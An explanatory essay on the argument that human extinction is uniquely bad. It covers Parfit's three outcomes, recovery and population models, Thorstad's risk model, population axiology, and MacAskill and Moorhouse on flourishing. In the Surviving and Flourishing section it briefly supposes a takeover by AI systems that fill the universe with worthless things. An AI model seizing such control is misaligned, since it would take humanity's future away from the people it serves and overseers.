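# Does the loss of a utopian future make human extinction uniquely bad? The argument and what ordinary people think of it

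## What does it mean to call extinction uniquely bad?

Human extinction is the end of the human species, with no people ever living again. How bad that would be, and why, is a question that came late to ethics. Until the nineteenth century almost nobody in the West believed humanity could vanish, as Torres explains in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025). Most people thought of nature as a Great Chain of Being from which a perfect God would let no link go missing, and Christians expected the end of the world to open onto eternal life. Much of the present debate goes back to two pages at the close of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes:

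- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people now alive
- a nuclear war that kills 100% of them

A war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He predicted that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater", because only the war that kills everyone ends human history.

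### The two differences

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, the psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned Parfit's question into an experiment and named the two differences it involves. They used near-extinction to mean a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors that humanity might recover. The first difference is how much worse near-extinction is than no catastrophe, and the second difference is how much worse extinction is than near-extinction.

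They also changed the wording. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations that might sway people, and replaced the nuclear war with a catastrophe of no stated kind. They also lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80%, to make it easier to believe that the survivors could rebuild. This last change matters because Parfit's war would leave only 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, and his comparison assumes that those survivors could carry civilization on. If they could not, his second outcome would also end in extinction, only more slowly. The first step adds 99 times as many deaths as the second in Parfit's version, but only four times as many in the 80% version.

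Extinction is uniquely bad in a weak sense if the second difference is greater than the first, and in a strong sense if the second difference is very much greater. Parfit believed the strong claim. The two senses are easy to confuse. Schubert and colleagues introduce the phrase in its strong sense, but they asked participants only which difference was greater, so a participant who thought the second difference slightly larger would give the same answer as one who thought it a million times larger.

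A little notation makes the structure plainer. Write V for the value of an outcome. Then:

First difference = V(no catastrophe) − V(near-extinction)

Second difference = V(near-extinction) − V(extinction)

The first difference, between no catastrophe and near-extinction, and the second, between near-extinction and extinction, add up to the whole gap between no catastrophe and extinction. Calling extinction uniquely bad is a claim about how that gap divides. If no catastrophe is 100 and extinction is 0, the answer depends on where near-extinction falls between them. Someone who judges by the number of deaths alone will put Parfit's 99% war at 1, which makes the first difference 99 and the second 1. Someone who puts it at 60 holds that extinction is uniquely bad in the weak sense, because the second difference is 60 and the first is 40. Agreeing with Parfit means putting it close to 100, which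 sounds strange for a war that kills nearly 8 billion people.

All three people rank the outcomes in the same order, but they disagree about the size of the differences between them, which a ranking doesn't show. Comparing those differences requires a scale like temperature, where a rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and remains so after conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that writers on these subjects usually assume a scale of this kind for how well a person's life goes. Anyone who doubts that such a scale exists for whole outcomes has a reason to doubt that Parfit's question makes sense, as well as his answer to it.

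Torres also pictures the disagreement as a graph in which the badness of a war rises with its death toll. For Parfit, the badness shoots up when the last person dies. His opponents think it levels off there, because nobody is left for anything to be bad for. The disagreement rests on a distinction between going extinct, a process that kills people and makes them suffer, and being extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. Both sides can agree on how terrible the process would be and still disagree about whether the state that follows is a further loss.

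### Bad, worse, and worst by the largest step

Three claims about extinction are easy to confuse: that it is bad, that it is worse than near-extinction, and that the difference in badness between near-extinction and extinction is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction.

Most people think human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether human extinction in the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. Between 66% and 70% of each sample chose "bad", 7% to 9% chose "good", and roughly a fifth to a quarter chose "neither". When Schubert and colleagues gave 183 Americans only two options, "bad" and "not bad", 78% chose "bad".

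It is even less controversial that extinction is worse than near-extinction. A person who cares only about deaths will accept this, since more people die. In the British group that Schubert and colleagues asked without further prompting, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Fewer than a quarter of those people, however, judged the difference between near-extinction and extinction to be larger than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction.

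The claim about the last step does not follow from the other two. If extinction is a great evil and near-extinction is almost as great, then extinction is bad, and worse than near-extinction, but not uniquely bad. The claim about the last step does imply the other two, because if near-extinction is worse than no catastrophe, and the second difference is greater than the first, then extinction must be worse than both. A survey showing that people dread extinction, or want governments to prevent it, is therefore no evidence that they agree with Parfit.

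The claim that extinction is bad also leaves unstated what it is worse than. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, borrows a case from the literature on the harm of death. A young woman steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills her. If the nearest alternative is that the bus injures her terribly and she dies a few weeks later, she seems to have lost very little by dying now. The sensible comparison is with a life in which no bus hits her. Mogensen proposes evaluating extinction the same way, by imagining its cause removed as completely as possible and asking how things would have gone. In Parfit's set-up, that means comparing extinction with peace, which spans both differences. The second difference alone is closer to the comparison with the injured woman, and it is large only if the survivors would have recovered.

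### What counts as extinction

The words "with no people ever living again" matter in the definition of extinction because people disagree about what counts as humanity. Torres points out that many futurists include any successors we might have, even ones that are not biological. So one person who says they oppose human extinction may want to keep *Homo sapiens*, while another would be content to see it replaced. Mogensen describes a future in which no human organisms remain, but billions of minds copied long ago from human brains run on computers, with a psychology much like ours. Humanity has died out in that future on a purely biological definition. But if those minds are people, then people go on living, and it is not extinction in the sense that matters for Parfit's argument.

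Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and that what people fear is extinction that comes too early. Extinction is also narrower than existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes about as bad as early extinction in which people survive, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers or a permanent worldwide tyranny. "Uniquely bad" compares extinction only with near-extinction, so someone can accept the claim and still think an everlasting tyranny worse than either.

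### Value, wellbeing and people who might exist

The value of an outcome is how good or bad it is from no one's point of view in particular, where an outcome is roughly a complete history of the world. Philosophers call a theory of which outcomes are better than others an axiology. An axiology does not by itself determine what anyone ought to do. For example, a person may think extinction is by far the worst outcome and still believe that some ways of preventing it are impermissible.

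The value of the future is how good everything after the present would be if humanity survived, counting good and bad together. Greaves's test for this is how much value would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The test leaves out the suffering of the dying but includes the years that people alive today would still have had and the good and harm humans would have done to other animals.

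Nobody knows how the future will go, so its value has to be estimated. This is usually done with expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Coleman and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 10% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble has an expected value of 100 lives, compared with one for the certain option. Similarly, if the survivors of a near-extinction had an even chance of rebuilding and would otherwise soon die out, half of the expected value of a recovered humanity would be lost before the last person died. That half would belong to the first difference. Mogensen leaves open whether expected value is the right way to weigh so large a gamble, but most statements of Parfit's argument rely on it or something close to it.

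Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Writers on population usually give each person a single level of wellbeing for their whole life, on a scale with a zero point. A life above zero is worth living, while a life below zero is so bad that, for the sake of the person living it, it would have been better if it had never begun. It is hard to say where the zero point lies, and its position can greatly affect how we value a future with trillions of lives.

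On the total view, which Greaves calls totalism, the value of an outcome is the sum of wellbeing in it, whoever has it. That sum is the number of people who ever live multiplied by their average wellbeing. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists, or will exist, in it.

A small example shows how these views differ. In one outcome, ten people live, each with a wellbeing of 50. In a second, the same ten people live equally well and five more live at 40. The totals are 500 and 700, so on the total view the first outcome is worse by 200. On a person-affecting view it is not worse at all, because the ten people are equally well off in both outcomes and the other five do not exist in the first to be worse off. Extinction is like the first outcome on an enormous scale, except that it also kills everyone alive at the time, which is terrible on both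 views.

### The argument in outline

In its most common form, the argument that extinction is uniquely bad has four premises. The first is that people could rebuild after near-extinction but not after extinction. The second is that if humanity survives, its future could be so long that the people yet to live would vastly outnumber those alive now. The third, the quality premise, is that this future would be good enough, once its miseries are weighed against its joys, for its loss to matter greatly. The fourth is that an outcome is worse when people who would have had good lives never exist. The total view implies this fourth premise, and Mogensen spells out the result. If our descendants would be vast in number and their lives reasonably good, the deaths of the billions now living would be only a very small part of what extinction destroys. Near-extinction causes most of those deaths but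 may leave the rest of the future intact. The conclusion is that the difference between near-extinction and extinction is very much greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction, which makes extinction uniquely bad in the strong sense.

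## Why would losing the future outweigh the deaths?

Parfit's reason is mainly how much time humanity could have left. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity survives, civilization so far may turn out to be a tiny part of its whole history. Parfit compared that possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. Five thousand years out of a billion is one part in 200,000, which is a little under half a second in a day.

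### Who would agree with Parfit

Parfit thought two very different groups would share his view. One is classical utilitarians, who accept the total view and think that wellbeing consists of happiness. For them, extinction is so bad because of all the happiness that nobody will ever have. According to Parfit, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already thought that the destruction of mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime.

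The other group sees little value in a sum of happiness. They value what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. They would agree with Parfit because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead, which may give them a reason to think extinction uniquely bad that doesn't depend on how happy people will be. Parfit's favourite example was his own subject, non-religious ethics. He thought it had more room to advance than any other field because very few people before recent times had made it their life's work, and many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960.

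Parfit's argument in this passage depends on how much history is left. He expects progress in art, science and ethics, but he doesn't claim that the future will be a utopia, that war or poverty will end, or that people will be much happier than they are now. His argument still needs the quality premise, but on the total view a very long future of fairly ordinary lives could satisfy it.

### How many lives are at stake

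Later writers put numbers on the loss. Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, cites an estimate by the scientists Carl Sagan and Richard Turco that, if we count the people who would never live, a war killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than one killing 99%. The best-known figure comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) takes Parfit's billion years, assumes the Earth could support at least a billion people throughout, and gets at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. That is more than a million for each person alive today.

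This is Bostrom's cautious estimate, which leaves out space travel. If people spread through the reachable universe, he estimates at least 10^34 years of human life. If most future minds run on computers, the estimate rises to at least 10^54 years of experience. Even on the cautious estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

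To infer the value of the future from the number of lives in it, Bostrom assumes something like the total view. On this view, a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or on whether the person already exists. Many philosophers reject the claim about existence because they doubt that it is a loss when happy people never exist.

### How long a future is long enough

Extinction can be uniquely bad in the weak sense even if the future would hold far fewer than 10^16 lives. Simple algebra shows how large a future is enough. Neither Parfit nor Bostrom presents the argument this way, and the numbers below are only an illustration.

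Take the total view, and suppose that N people are alive, with h good years ahead of them on average. A near-extinction kills a share q of them. The survivors recover with probability p. If they do, the rest of history goes on as it would have. If they don't, all of it is lost. F is the value of the future, leaving out the years still ahead of people now alive so that nothing counts twice. With extinction set at zero and everything measured in good years of life:

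V(no catastrophe) = Nh + F

V(near-extinction) = (1 − q)Nh + pF

Subtracting gives the two differences:

First difference = qNh + (1 − p)F

Second difference = (1 − q)Nh + pF

The second difference is greater than the first exactly when

(2p − 1)F > (2q − 1)Nh

The left-hand side is how much more of the later future is lost in the second step than in the first. The right-hand side is how much more life people alive today lose in the first step than in the second.

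Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that they have 40 good years left on average, and that future lives are about as good as today's. The living then have 320 billion good years ahead of them. A catastrophe that kills 80% of them takes away 256 billion of those years, and killing the remaining 20% takes away another 64 billion. The gap is 192 billion years, which a population of 8 billion lives through in 24 years. So if recovery is certain, the second difference is greater as long as people not yet born would live the equivalent of more than 24 years at today's population. For Parfit's 99% war, the figure is about 39 years. On the total view, a few more generations of humanity are therefore enough to support the weak claim.

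A lower chance of recovery quickly increases how long the future must be. If p is 0.75, the future must last 48 years instead of 24 for the 80% catastrophe, and 78 years for Parfit's war. The required length keeps growing as p falls towards one half. At one half or below, no future is long enough, because near-extinction then destroys at least half of the expected future as well as causing most of the deaths.

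The strong sense is far more sensitive to p. With certain recovery and Bostrom's 10^16 lives, the second difference after a 99% war is about three million times the first. With p at 0.75, it is never more than three times the first, even if the future is infinitely long, because the 99% war already removes a quarter of the expected future and killing the last 1% removes only the other three quarters. As the future gets longer, the ratio approaches p/(1 − p), so recovery has to be about 99.9% certain for the second difference to be a thousand times the first. Parfit didn't give a number for "very much greater" or discuss the chance of recovery in this passage, but his claim requires that chance to be high.

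### Would the survivors recover?

Humanity could lose its future after a near-extinction if the survivors died out or if they lived on without ever rebuilding. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has looked at both possibilities.

Rodriguez argues in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* that extinction within a generation would be very unlikely after a catastrophe that killed 90% of people, wrecked infrastructure and brought on a nuclear winter. She thinks it would still be fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 survivors. By her estimate, extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, far fewer than the 80 million Parfit's war would leave.

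Her reasons are that survivors could live on stored food and other leftover supplies while they learned to farm and fish, and that they would live in many scattered groups. Between 100 and 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the Earth, so humanity would go extinct only if every group died out. She imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is about 1 in 3,000. This calculation treats the groups' fates as independent, but a long winter or a spreading disease could strike many of them together. As Rodriguez says, the more their fates are linked, the more her calculation understates the danger.

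In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez considered whether survivors could rebuild if they lost agriculture as well as industry. Agriculture began independently in several parts of the world once the climate had settled after the last ice age, which suggests that people would invent it again. The industrial revolution happened only once, so it is harder to know how much luck it took. But survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal that early humans lacked. Her best guess was that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000. She put the yearly chance that natural causes would wipe out humanity at 1 in 870,000. Comparing this with the recovery times, she estimated a 97% to 99.99% chance of regaining a technological civilization.

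In the formula above, 97% would let the second difference reach about 32 times the first, and 99.99% about 10,000 times. Rodriguez's range therefore comfortably supports the weak sense, but leaves the size of the second difference very uncertain. The range is probably too high, because it is based on natural extinction being the only thing that could stop recovery, which leaves out the possibility that a society survives but stays poor. Rodriguez later called the draft outdated and said she now thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

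Most people who write about this expect recovery. David Thorstad criticizes the astronomical claims that others draw from Parfit, but in a post on his paper *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he too thinks survivors of a 99% catastrophe could rebuild civilization and likely would. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* gives much the same reasons for hope as Rodriguez but warns that there has been very little research on recovery. The forum essay *Irrecoverable collapse* goes further, describing recovery as an assumption that the field took from Parfit at the start.

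Even a full technological recovery might not restore the future that people had before. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* separates the chance that survivors rebuild from the chance that a rebuilt civilization goes on to flourish, and finds that almost nobody has studied the second. Each civilization uses up easily reached resources, which could make the next rise harder, though people tend to assume that humanity can repeat what it did once as often as necessary. The p in the formula has to cover both chances, so it is best read as the share of the future's value that would remain, on average, after near-extinction.

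### Would the population recover?

On the total view, technology matters only through the lives it makes possible, so the number of people has to recover too. That depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, grant Parfit's followers their ethics and question this part of their demography. They compare three models of how people decide on the size of their families:

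- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe each survivor has more land, so people grow richer and have more children until the population is back where it was.
- In the social determinants model, norms about the ideal family decide the matter. If half the population dies, the population stays at half of what it would have been until the norms change.
- In the Barro–Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, survivors earn more and can afford more children, but time away from work to raise them also costs more. With ordinary values for the model's parameters, any catastrophe that kills more than about 13% of people reduces the population by an even larger share in the long run.

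Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into the exact figures from the Barro–Becker model. Their main point is that only the Malthusian model guarantees recovery, and that economists generally think that model fits modern societies badly because birth rates have fallen as people have become richer.

Recovery is even less certain when a catastrophe destroys property as well as people, as Parfit's nuclear war would. If a war kills half the population and destroys half the machines and buildings, each survivor has as much to work with as before, so wages and the number of children people choose to have don't change. The population stays 50% lower. If natural resources shrink in the same proportion, the population doesn't recover even in the Malthusian model. Alexandrie concludes in a later summary that "nothing guarantees recovery".

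If this is right, even the weak sense fails. When an 80% catastrophe leaves the population 80% lower forever, humanity has only a fifth of the future it would otherwise have had. The first difference is then four times the second, however long the future lasts. If a war kills 99% and the loss is also permanent, the first difference is 99 times the second. Counting only the deaths gives the same ratios.

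But the models produce this result only if the same pattern of family life lasts as long as humanity does. That may be a fair assumption for a century or two, but it is very hard to believe over a million years, since even a slight rise in birth rates above replacement would eventually close the gap. Alexandrie and Eden themselves say that scarce resources could limit population again, for instance if evolution favours people who want large families. And the Malthusian model fits modern societies badly partly because industry made land and other resources go much further. Survivors who had lost their industry might face the conditions Malthus described again, with plenty of empty land. So the models are a good reason not to assume that the population would recover, but only weak evidence that it never would.

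People can also improve the chance of recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models civilizations that collapse and rebuild, gives the example of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Arctic, which holds over a million seed samples. Such preparations make near-extinction less bad without changing how bad extinction would be, so they shrink the first difference and enlarge the second.

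### What if the danger never goes away?

Thorstad objects that humanity won't benefit from a billion habitable years if it destroys itself in the next thousand. Many people who think the future could be astronomically valuable also think the risk of losing it is high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad points out that if the risk stays that high, the future will probably be short.

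His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. At a risk of 20%, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected value of the future:

v(1 − r)/r

When r, the risk of extinction per century, is small, the expected future lasts about 1/r centuries. A risk of 20% gives four centuries, and a risk of 0.1% gives nearly a thousand. The risk would have to be about one in ten million per century for the expected future to last as long as Parfit's billion years.

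Thorstad also lets value grow from one century to the next. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on, the expected future at 20% risk is worth 20 present centuries. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 180. Both figures are higher than they would be without growth, but far below the value of a billion years.

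Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk may not be astronomically valuable. His model affects Parfit's comparison less. The table shows how many times greater the second difference is than the first after a 99% war. The calculation uses the same 8 billion people with 40 years left and subtracts those years from Thorstad's totals.

| Expected future | Recovery certain | Recovery 99% likely | Recovery 75% likely |
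|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk per century (4 centuries) | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.1% risk per century (999 centuries) | 2,500 | 95 | 3 |
| Bostrom's billion people for a billion years | 3.2 million | 99 | 3 |

Every number in the table is above one, so extinction is always uniquely bad in the weak sense. Even a risk of 50% per century would leave an expected future of one more century at today's population. People already alive account for about 40 years of that, and the remaining 60 are still more than the 39 required in Parfit's war when recovery is certain. But constant risk greatly weakens the case that extinction is uniquely bad in the strong sense. At 20% per century the second difference is nine times the first, which is perhaps "very much greater" but isn't a million times greater. The table also shows that if recovery is only 75% likely, it makes little difference whether the future lasts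 for centuries or for a billion years.

Falling birth rates threaten the length premise in a similar way. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that birth rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster and further than most people realise, and could leave it small enough for a lesser disaster to wipe out. According to the forum post *How do longtermists respond to "With a Whimper"?*, they project only 30 billion future people if these birth rates continue. That is tiny beside 10^16, but at 80 years each, those lives add up to 300 years at today's population, which is again enough for the weak sense and far too little for the astronomical figures.

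### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. On this view, humanity is living through what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". We have recently become able to destroy ourselves and haven't yet learned to control that power, but if we get through the next few centuries we will be much safer.

Thorstad accepts that this would change the result if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on. Humanity has a 64% chance of reaching safety, and the expected future rises from four centuries to about 640. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the chance of reaching safety is only about 1%, and the expected future falls to about 15 centuries.

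Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. He considers three reasons to expect safety. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, but he thinks proponents are vague about how this would happen and why it would reduce the risk so much. The second is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the dangers that worry people most come from technology, and that it assumes societies will spend their money in the best way. The third is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the next century,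 and an engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers. Thorstad does not address the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

These are good reasons not to count on a time of perils, but the expected future can be astronomical even if a time of perils is unlikely. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* reports a rough estimate by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion. Multiplying these gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Under a constant risk of 20% per century, the chance of lasting even a billion years is effectively zero, so Beckstead's first estimate requires at least a 1% chance that the risk falls almost to nothing. To reject it, someone would have to be more than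 99% sure that the risk will never fall that far, and Thorstad's objections don't justify that much confidence. His argument therefore doesn't rule out the millions in the bottom row of the table, but those figures then depend on a small chance of an enormous future, and anyone who distrusts expected value in such gambles has reason to distrust the figures too.

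## How good does the future have to be?

The second difference is the greater one beyond 24 years for an 80% catastrophe and beyond 39 years for Parfit's war. These figures assume that future lives will be about as good as today's. Those lives may be much worse or much better than ours, so the quality premise needs its own argument.

### Length can make up for quality

On the total view, the value of a future is roughly the number of people alive at a time, multiplied by how long humanity lasts and by how good an average year of life is. A rise in one can make up for a fall in another. If a future year of life is only a tenth as good as a year today, the 24 years become 240 and the 39 become 390. If it is a hundredth as good, they become 2,400 and 3,900. If humanity had Bostrom's population of a billion for a billion years, and each year of life were worth only a millionth of one of ours,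 the second difference after a 99% war would still be about three times the first.

So extinction can be uniquely bad in the weak sense without a utopian future, if the future is long and its average quality is above zero. Quality matters more when the future is short. If the lives in Spears and Geruso's projection were a tenth as good as ours, the projected 300 years at today's population would count as only 30. That would be enough to make extinction uniquely bad in the comparison with the 80% catastrophe, but not in the one with Parfit's war.

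A utopian future makes the loss larger, though it doesn't remove the limit set by uncertain recovery. It also makes it safer to assume that the future is worth having at all. Suppose the average future life scores 5 on some scale of wellbeing, but we may have misplaced the zero point by as much as 10. Such lives might be worse than nothing, and a longer future would then be worse than a shorter one. If the average is 80, the same mistake still leaves it at 70 or more.

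### Views on which a long, modest future is not enough

Many philosophers object to this trade between quality and quantity. Its best-known result is that for any population of people with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit himself named this the repugnant conclusion. He imagined people who never suffer but have nothing except muzak and potatoes. On the total view, a future of such lives would be better than a thousand years of utopia if it lasted for enough millions of years. Mogensen examines several views that avoid or soften this result, and most of them make the quality premise harder to satisfy.

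The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results, so a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above c. If c is 20, a life at 60 adds 40, but a life at 15 takes away 5, even though the person living it is glad to be alive. A long future of lives at 15 would then be worse than no future, and the longer it lasted, the worse it would be. A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion and also explains why one long life with a wellbeing of 10 might be better than two short ones with 5 each.

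On the average view, the future is good if it raises the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so people in the future only have to be better off on average than people in the past. How good the future can be depends almost entirely on how well off they are, and very little on how long it lasts. If 100 billion people have lived so far with an average wellbeing of 20, and everyone in the future has 30, the future will raise the average by less than 10 however long it lasts. A very long utopia at 90 could raise it by almost 70.

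A third option keeps the total view but gives each life two scores, one for higher pleasures such as understanding and art, and one for lower pleasures such as comfort. It compares the total higher scores first and uses the lower scores only to break ties. On this view, no number of lives of muzak and potatoes could be as good as one life with some higher pleasure.

Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as art, science and politics, much like the people Parfit expected to agree with him because of "ideal goods". Mogensen points out that Parfit seems to judge a history by its highest achievements, so more centuries help only if they contain something greater than the past does. The philosopher Thomas Hurka finds it more plausible to average excellence than to add it up. Mogensen suggests, for example, that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement overall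 if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. If the same is true of humanity's record, a long, comfortable future with few achievements could make it worse. Hurka also suggests that the first ascent of a mountain is worth more than later ones, so even an energetic civilization might eventually run out of great things to do. A perfectionist could therefore want humanity to survive only if the future will be remarkable.

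### What humanity could achieve and what to expect

Parfit said little in 1984 about how happy future people would be, but he returned to the question in *On What Matters* (2011), where he was inclined to believe that the past had contained more happiness than suffering. He also wrote that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen quotes this line and remarks that it is far from saying that they will.

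Parfit sounded more confident in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017). He wrote that life can be wonderful as well as terrible, that we will have more and more power to make it good, and that future people may achieve great goods that we can't yet imagine. He thought some of them might live lives that would give everyone, even those who had suffered most, reason to be glad that the universe exists, though nothing they did could justify that suffering. In an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, Parfit (2017) moved from what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years to the conclusion that it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people.

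Toby Ord opens *The Precipice* (2020) with the same kind of conditional hope: "If all goes well, human history is just beginning." Humanity would have time to end disease, poverty and injustice forever, and if people learned to travel further into space, they could have trillions of years and billions of worlds. Ord describes his subject as "potential, not prophecy". As Mogensen observes, a pessimist could accept everything Ord says about humanity's potential and still predict that we will waste it.

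The difference matters because Parfit's argument usually relies on expected value. Suppose the best future humanity could reach is worth 100, and we have a 10% chance of reaching it and will otherwise get a future worth 5. The expected value of the future is then 14.5. Extinction would destroy all of humanity's potential, but the expected loss would be 14.5, not 100. Of that 14.5, 10 comes from the chance of the best future, so a utopia can be unlikely and still account for most of the expected loss.

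### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse examine how large the gap is between what humanity could achieve and what we should expect. A forerunner is Nick Beckstead's dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), in which he argued that the general path our descendants take over the very long run matters most.

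In a supplement to the series, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell use a simple model:

Expected value of the future ≈ Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the chance that nothing this century leaves humanity with a future worth almost nothing. Extinction would do that, and so would a takeover by AI systems that filled the universe with worthless things. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one so good that only one in 10,000 possible futures would be as good or better.

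On this scale, extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A eutopia, or near-best future, scores above 0.9, and a mostly-great future scores above 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse define these numbers using gambles. A future scores below 0.5 if getting it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. This comparison is about value, so someone can accept it and still think it would be wrong to toss the coin.

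In their illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. If the best feasible future is worth 100 points, the expected value is 8. Guaranteeing survival without improving the future would raise it to 10, a gain of 2 points. Achieving the best feasible future without making survival more likely would raise it to 80, a gain of 72. The problem of not flourishing is therefore 36 times as large as the problem of not surviving.

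The result depends heavily on the two inputs. The last row of the table is an added illustration, and the other rows use figures from the supplement.

| Chance of surviving | Value of the future if we survive | Points gained by solving survival | Points gained by solving flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
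| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 30% | 60% | 42 | 12 | 0.3 |

Mathematically, the larger problem is always the one with the lower percentage. Someone who thinks humanity will probably destroy itself, but would do very well if it survived, should worry more about survival. MacAskill and Trammell put the ratio at around 100. MacAskill explains in a comment on *Should We Aim for Flourishing Over Mere Survival* that the 20% risk is only illustrative. His own estimate is a little lower and includes every way the future could end up worth almost nothing.

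### Why a great future may be a narrow target

This argument depends on the low figure for flourishing. MacAskill and Moorhouse test it on what they call a common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this future, which most people would probably call about as good as things can get, could have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

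The simplest reason is size. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, then a civilization that fills one galaxy is worth billions of times as much as one that stays in our solar system. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible. The reasoning that made extinction look so terrible applies here too, because trillions of missing lives are also a loss if humanity survives but stays small.

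Even a civilization that filled the universe could fill it with the wrong things. A society devoted to friendship and achievement may waste most of its resources if only conscious experience matters, while a universe of blissful minds that do nothing may be nearly worthless if friendship and achievement matter in themselves. People could also treat digital minds as property, ban something of great value, or let a few people claim all the resources of space. Those living in such a society might find it hard to notice the mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that for most of history people lived with slavery or the subjugation of women, and that many of them, including some of the victims, saw nothing wrong.

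If the value of the future is a product of several factors rather than a sum, one bad mistake can destroy most of it. For example, six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02, because one of them scores 0.03. Another version of the model has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, and three in four score less than 0.034.

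On many views that limit how much value the future can have, its quality still has to be almost perfect. If a common-sense utopia is already most of the way to the limit, filling more galaxies can add little good, but small flaws can still subtract a lot. Suppose good things can add at most 100 and bad things can subtract at most 100, and that n star systems of either get n/(n + 1) of the way to the limit. A utopia around one star is then worth 50. If people settle all 10^22 stars within reach and one star system's worth of resources goes to something bad, the good adds almost exactly 100 and the bad subtracts 50, so the total is again about 50. With ten bad star systems, it falls to about 9.

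The problem goes away if we subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit afterwards. A common-sense utopia can then be close to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that tiny changes would then have enormous effects. If good and bad exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, the whole would be worth no more than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would turn it into a mostly-great future. That is strange, but so is the alternative. If a common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best future, then a tiny chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a hundred billion wonderfully happy people for certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive.

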